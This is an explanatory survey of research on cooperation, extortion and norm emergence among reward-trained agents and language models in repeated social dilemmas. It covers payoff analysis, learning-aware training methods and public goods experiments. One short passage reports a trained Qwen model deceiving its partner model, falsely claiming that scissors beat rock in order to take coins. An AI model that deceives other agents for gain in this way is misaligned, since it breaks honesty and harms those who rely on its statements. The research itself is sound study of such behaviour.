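# Cooperation and norm emergence among AI agents in repeated games

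## Repeated games, norms, and where an agent's strategy comes from

Research on cooperation among AI agents studies programs that choose their own actions and interact repeatedly in situations where each can gain at the others' expense. Some are small learning programs whose only information about the world is the payoffs they have collected. Others are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and respond to a description of the situation with a move. Groups of these agents sometimes settle into steady cooperation under shared rules, and sometimes into mutual defection, which leaves every member with lower payoffs than cooperation would have produced.

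Researchers study both outcomes with games that economists first used on people. Most of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. In a repeated game, the players face the same dilemma several times, so their choices can depend on what happened before.

### Three games

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story in which the police question two suspects separately, and each must decide whether to stay silent (which counts as cooperating with the other suspect) or to confess (defecting). Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark that puts language models into social dilemmas, gave the game these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

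| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So both players defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. Game theorists call the four payoffs temptation (T = 3), reward (R = 2), punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0), and any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

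A public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had four players decide whether to put their points into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. If each player starts with 10 points, contributing them adds 20 to the pot but returns only 5 to the contributor, who loses 5 points whatever the other three do. Yet everyone finishes with 20 if all four contribute, and with only 10 if nobody does. When three contribute, they finish with 15 each, while the free rider, who takes a share of the pot without contributing, finishes with 25.

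In the donation game, one player can pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, refusing saves the donor one point and deprives the recipient of two. If two players who each hold one point face this choice simultaneously, their payoffs match the table above, so the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 is a donation game played in both directions. Researchers like the one-directional version because the donor need never meet the recipient again, in which case any return has to come from someone else.

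Some games count as social dilemmas only once a player reasons about how the other will respond. In a trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money, and a trustee then decides whether to share the proceeds. Investing is a mistake only if the trustee keeps everything. A self-interested trustee will do that, so an investor who anticipates it keeps the money.

### Equilibrium and the known last round

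An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A player who switches to cooperation alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

Repetition may make cooperation possible, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds, but this depends on how the game ends. If both players know the game lasts ten rounds, both defect in the tenth because there is no future cooperation to preserve. They also defect in the ninth, since nothing they do then can change what happens in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, leaves constant defection as the only subgame perfect equilibrium. In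 such an equilibrium, neither player would want to change strategy at any point the game could reach, including points it never actually reaches.

People do not play this way. They cooperate for long stretches of a game with a known length, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that even in the final round the cooperation rate typically settles between 10 and 20 per cent. Philosophers have also found the argument fragile, because it assumes that after nine rounds of unbroken cooperation each player still expects the other to reason like a textbook defector, despite the evidence of those rounds. A small doubt about how the other player reasons can be enough to make the argument fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a 1982 proof by Kreps and colleagues that if a rational player thinks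 the other may be following a simple reciprocal strategy, there are equilibria in which both defect only near the end.

Backward induction cannot start when a game has no last possible round. Experimenters create such games by drawing lots after each round, so that another round follows with a fixed continuation probability, written δ. At δ = 0.8 a game lasts five rounds on average, but the chance of another round is still 0.8 however many have been played. Backward induction still works when the players are unsure when the game will end but both know it cannot run past round 100. They know they would defect in round 100 if they got there, and cooperation unravels backward from that point.

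What players know about when a game will end matters as much as when it ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma, and the first version of the paper scored their cooperation as a departure from backward induction. But the prompts gave only the number of the current round, not the total. The corrected version drops the comparison, since sustained cooperation (between 89 and 95 per cent, through round 15) can be good play in a game with no announced end. Li and Shirado deliberately hid the end, telling their models only that future interactions were uncertain. They did this partly to avoid a collapse in the last round and partly because the models might have been trained on the literature on repeated games.

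### When cooperation pays

When players don't know which round will be the last, a short sum gives the value of cooperating. Suppose both follow grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects once and then defects in every later round. In each round, a player earns 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

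A player who keeps cooperating earns 2 in every round that takes place. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so the expected total is 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. At a continuation probability of 0.8, the value Tewolde and colleagues used, cooperating yields 10 and defecting yields 3 + 4 = 7. At 0.5, both yield 4. Delaying defection does not help, because the continuation probability is the same in every round and so the same comparison applies.

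For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where the numerator is the extra payoff from one defection and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a partner and for mutual defection. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0. The threshold for that game is 7/20, or 0.35, and their continuation probability of 0.8 is well above it.

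These calculations use grim trigger mostly because it makes them easy. Hardly anyone would recommend it in practice, since one mistake ends cooperation permanently. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) computes its thresholds with grim trigger, but the accompanying code uses a milder strategy that punishes for a limited time.

The best-known mild strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who defects once against it and then makes amends gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, if there is one, so with these payoffs the threshold is again 1/2. Tit-for-tat became famous around 1980, when it won a tournament of programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit. It then won a second tournament against 63 entrants who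 had seen the first results. Axelrod credited four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily understand it. Its reputation has since declined somewhat. In a rerun with Axelrod's parameters two decades later, it finished fourteenth of fifty. Two tit-for-tat players will also keep punishing each other in turn after a single slip. The strategy is still useful for describing some AI models. Anwar and Georgalos found that it fitted GPT-5.2 best in every version of their experiment, although the model punished defections for longer than people did.

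Both strategies are forms of direct reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped you. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others, based on their reputation. It also requires players to learn what happened in encounters they took no part in, and to have an assessment rule that decides which actions earn a good reputation. The threshold for cooperation can still be the same. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains a proof for a donation game in which partners change and everyone sees every act. If all players cooperate until anyone defects, and then all stop, cooperating is worthwhile as long as the weight on the future is at least c/b. With a cost (c) of 1 and a benefit (b) of 2, the threshold is again 1/2.

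Agents can cooperate above the threshold, but the theory does not show that they will. Constant defection remains an equilibrium at every continuation probability, since nobody gains by cooperating alone. Folk theorems show that when the future matters enough, almost any level of cooperation between none and full is an equilibrium too. Tewolde and colleagues prove a version that also covers reputation, mediators and contracts. The theory therefore leaves open which outcome a given group of agents will reach, and language models do not seem to weigh future gains against the immediate gain from defecting. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the continuation probability of a repeated trust game from 0.70 to 0.95. Most models earned the most at about 0.925, where their cooperation was also close to its peak. Beyond that point, a longer future helped some models and hurt others. This is compatible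 with the theorems, but it would be odd behaviour for agents that cooperate to protect future gains.

### Strategies, conventions and norms

A strategy is a rule that gives one player a move for every history that player might face. Tit-for-tat is a strategy even if no other player knows of it, whereas conventions and norms belong to groups.

A convention is a shared choice among equally good options, which people follow because others follow it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates it with two friends who want to eat dinner together and don't mind where. If both go to Luigi's or both go to Fabio's, each gets a payoff of 1; if they miss each other, each gets 0. Once Luigi's is their habit, neither has any reason to go elsewhere, though Fabio's would have done just as well. Driving on the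 right works the same way. Nobody needs to police such a convention, because people who break it mostly hurt themselves.

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, upheld by approval, disapproval or sanctions. Norms are needed where people would gain by acting otherwise. If everyone else pays into a common pot, their paying alone gives me no selfish reason to pay, and it makes free riding more comfortable. The boundary between norms and conventions is disputed. Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms because people come to resent those who break them, and the economist Robert Sugden has argued that tit-for-tat could become a convention among players who meet indefinitely. However, the alternative to mutual tit-for-tat may be mutual defection, which is not an equally good option.

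Regular behaviour is not enough to show that a social norm exists, because it may be only a habit. Almost everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, and almost everyone would carry on if the neighbours stopped. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) uses this example in *The Rules We Live By* to separate habits from social norms. In her account, a rule is a social norm in a group when enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on condition that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to follow it. Some people must also believe that others may punish or reward them. Because the preference is conditional, an observer can distinguish a norm from a habit by checking whether behaviour changes when these expectations change but the payoffs stay the same.

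In repeated games, following a norm can look like reciprocity, because a tit-for-tat player also stops cooperating when others stop, without any view about what anyone ought to do. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to keep the others' expected behaviour fixed and vary only what they approve of, or what they can see. Bicchieri and Chavez did something close to this with people in 2010, in an experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes. One participant proposed to split ten dollars equally, to keep eight and give two, or to let a coin toss decide between those two splits. Most participants believed that most others regarded both the equal split and the coin toss as fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when the responder would know they had chosen it. With the same money on offer, the most frequent proposal became eight and two when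 the responder could not tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, and so could not hold the proposer to the fairness norm.

Records of play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma are poor evidence for norms because the only way to punish a defector is to defect. An agent that defects in round six may be breaking a rule or enforcing one, and the list of moves looks the same either way. Games avoid this problem when they give players a separate sanction that also lowers the punisher's own payoff, because punishing a free rider is then a different move from free riding. Sanctions are still only partial evidence of norms, because an agent may punish simply to retaliate, and Bicchieri points out that some norms operate without enforcement.

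Her test does not require an agent to think about a norm while following it. On her account, beliefs and preferences can be dispositions that become visible only when something upsets them. A researcher can therefore test a program by changing what it is told about the other agents, without first deciding what goes on inside it.

### Three sources of a strategy

A reward-trained agent learns its strategy by playing the game, without anyone describing cooperation to it. It starts with arbitrary behaviour, plays many rounds, and after each one shifts towards the actions that brought higher payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues note that agents learning independently on single-round dilemmas tend to end up defecting, as expected when defection yields a higher payoff whatever the opponent does.

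A language model has dispositions before the game starts. Its developers first train it to predict text, which includes stories about fairness and a good deal of game theory, and then adjust it using human ratings of its answers. It may cooperate in the first round of a game it has never played because it tends to answer such questions that way.

The remaining source of an agent's strategy is reasoning at the moment of choice. A reasoning model writes out extended intermediate steps before it answers, where it can compare payoffs, guess the other player's strategy or count the rounds left. A non-reasoning model skips these steps, though it can still be prompted to explain itself.

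It is tempting to treat dispositions and reasoning as rivals and to measure the effect of reasoning by setting one kind of model against the other. But reasoning models are pretrained too. Their deliberation uses what training put there, down to the vocabulary: in experiments by de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 explained a defection as part of a tit-for-tat strategy, by name. (Such explanations may also be rationalisations that do not reflect how the model reached its move.)

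In the same experiments, reasoning models played 20 rounds against scripted partners, some of them generous. In the last round, where a purely selfish calculation favours defection, Claude 4.6 always cooperated with the generous partners and GPT-5.2 always defected. The choice made by Google's Gemini 3 depended on the partner's reputation and, when that was bad, on the partner's facial expression. All three models reason before they answer, so the difference between them must come from their training or from how each one reasons.

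De Melo and colleagues also compared these models with an older, non-reasoning generation, but they acknowledge that the two groups also differ in training data, human feedback, scale and safety tuning. In one check, a "harmony game" where cooperating is best for the player whatever the partner does, the older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time and the newer ones always did. When the researchers cut the newer models' reasoning budgets, those models still did better than the older ones, so part of the improvement probably came from training. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones gave explanations only in separate runs because asking for an explanation can alter behaviour.

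A cleaner experiment holds one model fixed and changes only how much it reasons. Li and Shirado did this by prompting a single model to work through more steps or to reconsider its answer. They also compared different models from the same companies, but this is weaker evidence about reasoning because the models may differ in other ways. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in single-round dilemmas whether reasoning is switched on or off, and they speculate that developers now train all their models on text that earlier models produced while reasoning. If they are right, even the single-model design has a limit, because switching off reasoning stops a model from deliberating in the moment but doesn't remove habits it learned from earlier deliberation.

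## Agents trained by reward alone

The strategy an agent learns from reward alone depends on the payoffs, the partners it met and its learning rule. Two such agents that learn separately usually end up defecting against each other. Much of the research since 2018 is about what has to change for them to cooperate.

### Why independent learners defect

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 many times, and neither remembers earlier rounds. One cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. Averaged over the four possible outcomes, the first agent's payoff per round is

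1 − p + 2q.

An agent loses one point by cooperating and gains two when its partner cooperates. Reinforcement learning raises the agent's payoff by lowering p, its probability of cooperating, whatever the partner's probability q is. The partner's training lowers q for the same reason. If both start by cooperating half the time, each averages 1.5 points a round. Once neither cooperates, each averages 1, having gained half a point from its own change and lost a whole point from its partner's.

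Memory can make cooperation worthwhile, but only with a partner that reciprocates enough. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability x after the agent cooperates, and with probability y after it defects. Cooperating still earns the agent one point less now, but it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by x − y, which is worth 2δ(x − y) points, where δ is the continuation probability. At δ = 0.8, the agent gains by cooperating only if x − y is greater than 0.625. This difference is 1 for a tit-for-tat partner, but close to 0 for a partner with random initial settings, because that partner has not yet learned to respond to anything. Both agents therefore learn to defect early in training, and soon there is hardly any cooperation left for either to reciprocate.

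The usual learning rule makes this worse because it treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. The partner is also learning, partly from the agent's own moves, and the agent's update doesn't account for that influence. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, name this as one of two basic obstacles. The other is that repeated games have many equilibria, so a process that reliably finds one may still find a bad one.

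Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. At the time, most research on reinforcement learning dealt with single agents or with agents whose interests coincided. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) cites the 1996 study as evidence that small networks trained this way tend towards constant defection. Under some assumptions, however, two Q-learners do reach cooperation. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues extended this research to "sequential" social dilemmas, where cooperating takes a whole course of action. To cooperate in a later game of this kind, a player has to leave the apples it could be eating and go to clean a river.

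### Learning that the partner learns

In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method that accounts for an agent's influence on its partner's learning. LOLA calculates how the partner's strategy would change after one or more ordinary learning steps, then adjusts the agent's own strategy to do well against that updated strategy. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, the calculation requires the partner's internal parameters, and the computation needed grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes the method impractical for large language models.

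For some years it was unclear why agents that selfishly manipulate each other's learning end up cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues found an explanation that depends on extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter makes cooperation the partner's best reply but keeps the larger share of the points. Suppose a player always answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation with cooperation only 70 per cent of the time. Over a long game, a partner who always defects averages 1 point a round and a partner who always cooperates averages 1.4, so an ordinary learner gradually learns to cooperate. The extorter then averages 2.3, more than the 2 it would get if both always cooperated.

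Two extorters of this kind do badly together, because each defection leads to another and they soon defect all the time. But each earns more reward by cooperating with the other, so training makes both more cooperative. In simulations by Meulemans and colleagues, strategies that had become extortionate against ordinary learners turned cooperative once two of them trained against each other.

Learning-aware agents came to cooperate when they trained with both ordinary learners and each other, but a group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Ordinary learners give learning-aware agents something to gain by abandoning defection, while other learning-aware agents keep extortion from raising their reward. This also explains why LOLA produces cooperation when it looks a few learning steps ahead but fails when it looks many steps ahead. After a few steps, the imagined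 partner still resembles the real one, which is itself an extorter. After twenty, the imagined partner has become easy to exploit, unlike the real one, so both agents keep attempting extortion.

The COALA-PG algorithm needs no access to the partner's parameters. The agent sees a long record of successive games, with its partner learning between them, and training treats the whole record as one game. An ordinary learner updates on a batch of parallel games, so a single move has only a small effect on the update, but that effect carries into every game in the batch. Methods that ignored this gave too much weight to the current game, and the whole group fell into defection. COALA-PG also worked in a two-player version of the river-cleaning game, in which players can freeze each other with a beam. Its agents shared the cleaning more evenly and used the beam less than agents trained with earlier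 methods.

### Adapting within a single game

COALA-PG still depends on a division between ordinary learners and learning-aware ones. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026) by using sequence models. These networks process the whole history of a game before each move, so they can adjust to a partner without changing their parameters. Such an agent can fill both roles because its quick adjustments during a game make it open to extortion, like an ordinary learner, while the slower training of its parameters can teach it to extort others.

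Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, each one point lower than in the earlier example. Learning agents played half their games against each other and half against fixed opponents. Each fixed opponent had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A learning agent had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves alone. In theory, backward induction rules out cooperation when the last round is known, but Weis and colleagues judged 100 rounds long enough for such small networks to play as if the game had no end.

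They trained agents in two ways. The first was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method that makes an action more likely when it has led to better results than expected. The second, which they devised, trains a model to predict all the moves and rewards in a game, beginning with 200,000 games between random fixed opponents. Before each move, the agent uses the model to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then shifts its choice towards the action with the better simulated payoff. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

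Two ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the set-up to see whether it mattered, both ended in mutual defection. In the first, they told the agent at the start who its partner was, including the five probabilities of a fixed opponent. An agent with this information has no need to learn from its partner's behaviour, and no partner can influence an agent that doesn't respond to it. In the second ablation they removed the fixed opponents, so that learning agents met only each other. (For the predictive method they also replaced the initial training games with random moves, so there the test removed two sources of variety at once. The A2C result is cleaner.)

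They then built up the mechanism in stages. First, they trained an agent only against fixed opponents, and it learned to find the best reply to each within a single game. Next, they froze that agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. The extorter averaged about 0.9 points with the predictive method and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Cooperation rose during each game and over training, although some A2C pairs later fell back into defection.

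Weis and colleagues suggest that language models might come to cooperate in the same way, since they already adapt to what they read and are trained on very varied behaviour. But their experiment used tiny networks in one two-player game, and results from language models so far are less encouraging.

### Reward training applied to language models

In a study that first appeared in November 2025, Piche and colleagues asked whether language models' tendency to cooperate persists after reward training. They trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with four to eight billion parameters, on three two-player games. One was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They labelled the moves A and B and left out the game's name so that the models could not rely on recalling text about it from their earlier training.

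In the other two games the players divided items that they valued differently. In the more elaborate one, Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each and then state simultaneously how many coins they want. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. The players do best overall by telling the truth and giving every coin to whoever values it more, which earns each player an average of about 50 points a round. If both always claim everything, they average 27.5.

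Every model became greedy in every game under ordinary reward training, in which each model played against itself and learned from its own payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other games, the Qwen models improved for a while and then collapsed, but the Llama and Gemma models started badly and became greedy without improving first. So the evidence that training destroyed existing cooperation is strongest for the prisoner's dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

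Weis and colleagues' language models also failed under these conditions, with each model playing only against a learning copy of itself. Their ability to adapt during a game did not prevent the usual result.

A small Qwen model trained against a fixed partner, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. It sometimes did this by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and reasoned about the arithmetic, but not about whether the other player might be deceiving it.

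Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks, changes the learning rule. An "advantage" is the difference between the return that followed a move and the return the agent would normally expect. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so that the weight on the move at time t becomes

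A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · (the discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages).

Here A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the new term and γ discounts events further away in time. If the game has been going well for the agent, the sum is positive and training reinforces moves that help the partner. If it has been going badly, the sum is negative and training reinforces moves that hurt the partner. The rule therefore rewards something close to tit-for-tat, although nobody programs that strategy into the agent. Duque and colleagues derived the rule by assuming that the partner tends to choose the actions it values most, so an agent can influence the partner's choices by changing what those actions are worth.

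With this rule, Qwen agents averaged 2.96 points a round with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation pays 3. With β at zero and everything else unchanged, they averaged 1. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues compared them with greedy agents from ordinary training and with cooperative agents that they had trained on the two players' combined payoff:

| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent's points per round | Second agent's points per round |
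|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training on the combined payoff gives the best result when all the agents are trained that way, but a very poor one against a greedy partner. Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from cooperation in return for protection against such partners. Its agents also took advantage of partners that never retaliated, as the last row shows. A new agent trained to earn as much as possible against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

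The method is also fragile. Two of eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended with greedy agents, and when Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to a model from another family, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down into malformed text. The researchers also had to choose β separately for each game. If β is too large, agents can increase the new term by doing badly themselves. Variety among partners helped here too, but less consistently than in the work of Weis and colleagues. About half of an agent's training matches were against older versions of itself. These matches were essential in one of the three games and made little difference in the other two, and without the new term they did not prevent greed.

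### Learning to punish and to comply

Advantage Alignment needs each partner's payoffs during training. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) point out that companies may not want to share their payoffs and that people cannot broadcast their rewards from moment to moment. Sanctions are easier to observe. For example, when a driver honks at another car, everyone nearby learns that the other driver has done something wrong. Two projects at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, examined whether reward-trained agents can learn norms from punishment.

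Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put groups of eight agents in a small world with berries of 24 colours (*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, 2022). Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and an agent that ate it got only 1 point per berry starting 100 steps later. Agents could also fire a beam at each other. The agent that fired lost 20 points and its target lost 35. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one looked a different colour to the others, and any agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20.

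Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because too much happened between eating it and being harmed. With a taboo, they did learn, and the group earned more even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Köster and colleagues then made a harmless berry taboo as well. During the middle part of training, groups with both taboos earned more than groups with only the useful one, even though each punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, they found a significant difference in the fourth, fifth and sixth, but only the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

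They explain this by the order in which agents learn. The agents first stop attacking others who have done nothing wrong, then become good at punishing offenders, and finally learn to avoid offending. Punishing takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, so a second taboo gives agents more practice. Later in training, groups with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one. Among the 15 groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early on tended to have less poisoning later (a correlation of −0.79). In the groups with both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

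Strictly speaking, this is not a social dilemma, because berries were plentiful and avoiding poison was in each agent's own interest. The agents also did not have to learn to punish at a loss to themselves, since the experimenters decided what counted as an offence and rewarded agents for punishing it. The study shows how enforcement can spread once it is rewarded, but not why it would be rewarded in the first place.

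It is also uncertain whether the agents had learned a norm in Bicchieri's sense, which is a rule people follow on condition that they expect others to follow it and to want it followed. When Köster and colleagues tested agents individually in a room containing only a single berry, the agents still avoided the taboo colours, which looks more like a habit. But agents could only ever see a small area around themselves, so they may not have been able to tell from an empty view that nobody was there to punish them.

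Vinitsky and colleagues went further by letting the agents develop the content of the rule. Every agent could see a public record of who had punished whom and what the target looked like at the time. It used this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. The agent received a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it didn't.

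In one of their two games, 16 agents could plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more common it was. Everyone benefited if the group planted a single colour, but half the agents preferred to eat red and half preferred green. Planting also took time away from eating, so agents had an incentive to leave planting to others. The group therefore needed a convention about which colour to plant and a norm against free riding. Agents took on the colour they had last planted and had a chance of turning grey when they ate, which usually made free riders easy to spot.

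Groups with the classifier settled on a dominant colour more often than groups of ordinary learners, and they earned more reward. They did not punish more often in this game, so the improvement must have come from whom they punished. Small accidents early in training became rules. If a few agents happened to punish those who weren't planting a certain colour, the classifiers learned the pattern, the bonus strengthened it, and deviating lowered an agent's reward. Some groups settled on blue this way, although every agent would have preferred red or green.

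Vinitsky and colleagues varied the design in the second game, which involved cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. Agents that learned only from punishments they had observed themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record. Agents whose classifiers kept learning throughout training improved quickly and then lost most of the gain. One possible reason is that once nobody free rides, the record contains no more punishments of free riders, and the classifier may stop predicting that the group disapproves of them. The researchers avoided this by stopping the classifier's training early, which preserved the rule the group had found, whether or not it was a good one.

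## Public goods games with reasoning switched on and off

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always chose to contribute to a common pot. Li and Shirado tested whether it would still cooperate when it had to reason before answering, and found that most of this cooperation disappeared.

### More reasoning from the same model

In the first experiment, GPT-4o played a single round of the public goods game in a group of four. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them.

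Li and Shirado controlled how much GPT-4o reasoned by requiring it to write a list with a fixed number of reasoning steps and then a conclusion. They prompted it again whenever the list was the wrong length. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 trials when it answered in a single step. With five or six steps, the cooperation rate fell by about 60 per cent. It did not recover with longer chains, and was 33 per cent at 15 steps.

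In one trial with five reasoning steps, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, compared the outcomes, and finally accounted for uncertainty and sought to maximise self-interest. It adopted this goal although the prompt had not mentioned self-interest or any other goal. If the goal had been to maximise the group's total, the same steps would have led it to cooperate.

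Li and Shirado also tested reflection by leaving the model's first answer in the conversation and adding, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This cut cooperation by 57.7 per cent, to roughly 40 trials in 100. The result is weaker evidence than the one from the reasoning steps, because a request to answer again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. The first answer was almost always to cooperate, so changing it would lower the rate, and choosing at random would give 50 per cent. The 33 per cent cooperation rate after 15 reasoning steps is harder to explain this way.

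Another possible problem is that cooperation was always "Option A". Li and Shirado acknowledge that models may favour an option for its position and that they did not randomise the order. However, GPT-4o did not simply pick the first option, as it chose Option A only 13 times in 100 in a later game where that meant punishing a partner.

### Six games and five families of models

The second experiment compared models sold with and without reasoning, again with 100 trials each. An early version of the paper covered four model families, and the published version added Alibaba's Qwen.

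Three of the games measure cooperation. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can give 100 points to the other, who receives double. The third is the public goods game already described.

The other three measure willingness to give up points to punish others. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers a share of 100 points and the model states the lowest offer it would accept. If it refuses, both get nothing. In second-party punishment, the model has given a partner 50 points and received nothing back, and it can give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In third-party punishment, it can do the same to a player who has taken points from someone else.

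| Without → with reasoning | Dictator: points given | Prisoner's dilemma: % cooperating | Public goods: % cooperating | Ultimatum: lowest offer accepted | Second-party: % punishing | Third-party: % punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
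| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 20 → 22 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 28 → 21 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

Cooperation is lower with reasoning in every family, but the size of the drop varies widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, while Qwen3-30B went from full cooperation to none in the prisoner's dilemma. These two rows are the most informative because each compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The difference between the two models presumably comes from training.

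DeepSeek-V3 fits the theory poorly in another way. It defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without any reasoning stage, yet it gave away almost half its points in the dictator game, where giving earns nothing in return. A greedy agent would, if anything, do the opposite. Perhaps the model was reproducing the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma. The reasoning models weren't thoroughly selfish either. As dictator, o1 gave away 42 points on average. No other player can defect in that game, so some of o1's defection elsewhere may come from expecting its partners to defect.

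Reasoning had mixed effects on punishment. With reasoning, the OpenAI, Google and Qwen models punished less, although in the ultimatum game the difference was not significant for Google's and only marginally significant for OpenAI's. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models punished less in the second-party game but more in the ultimatum and third-party games. GPT-4o rarely punished a partner who had let it down, but almost always punished someone who had harmed a stranger. Third-party punishment is better evidence of a norm because it cannot be retaliation. A single decision is still weak evidence of how agents enforce norms in a group. Piedrahita and colleagues studied group enforcement by letting agents sanction one another repeatedly.

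### What the models knew about the future

All these games lasted one round, but the models knew only that future interaction, the other players' trust level and the preferable strategies were uncertain.
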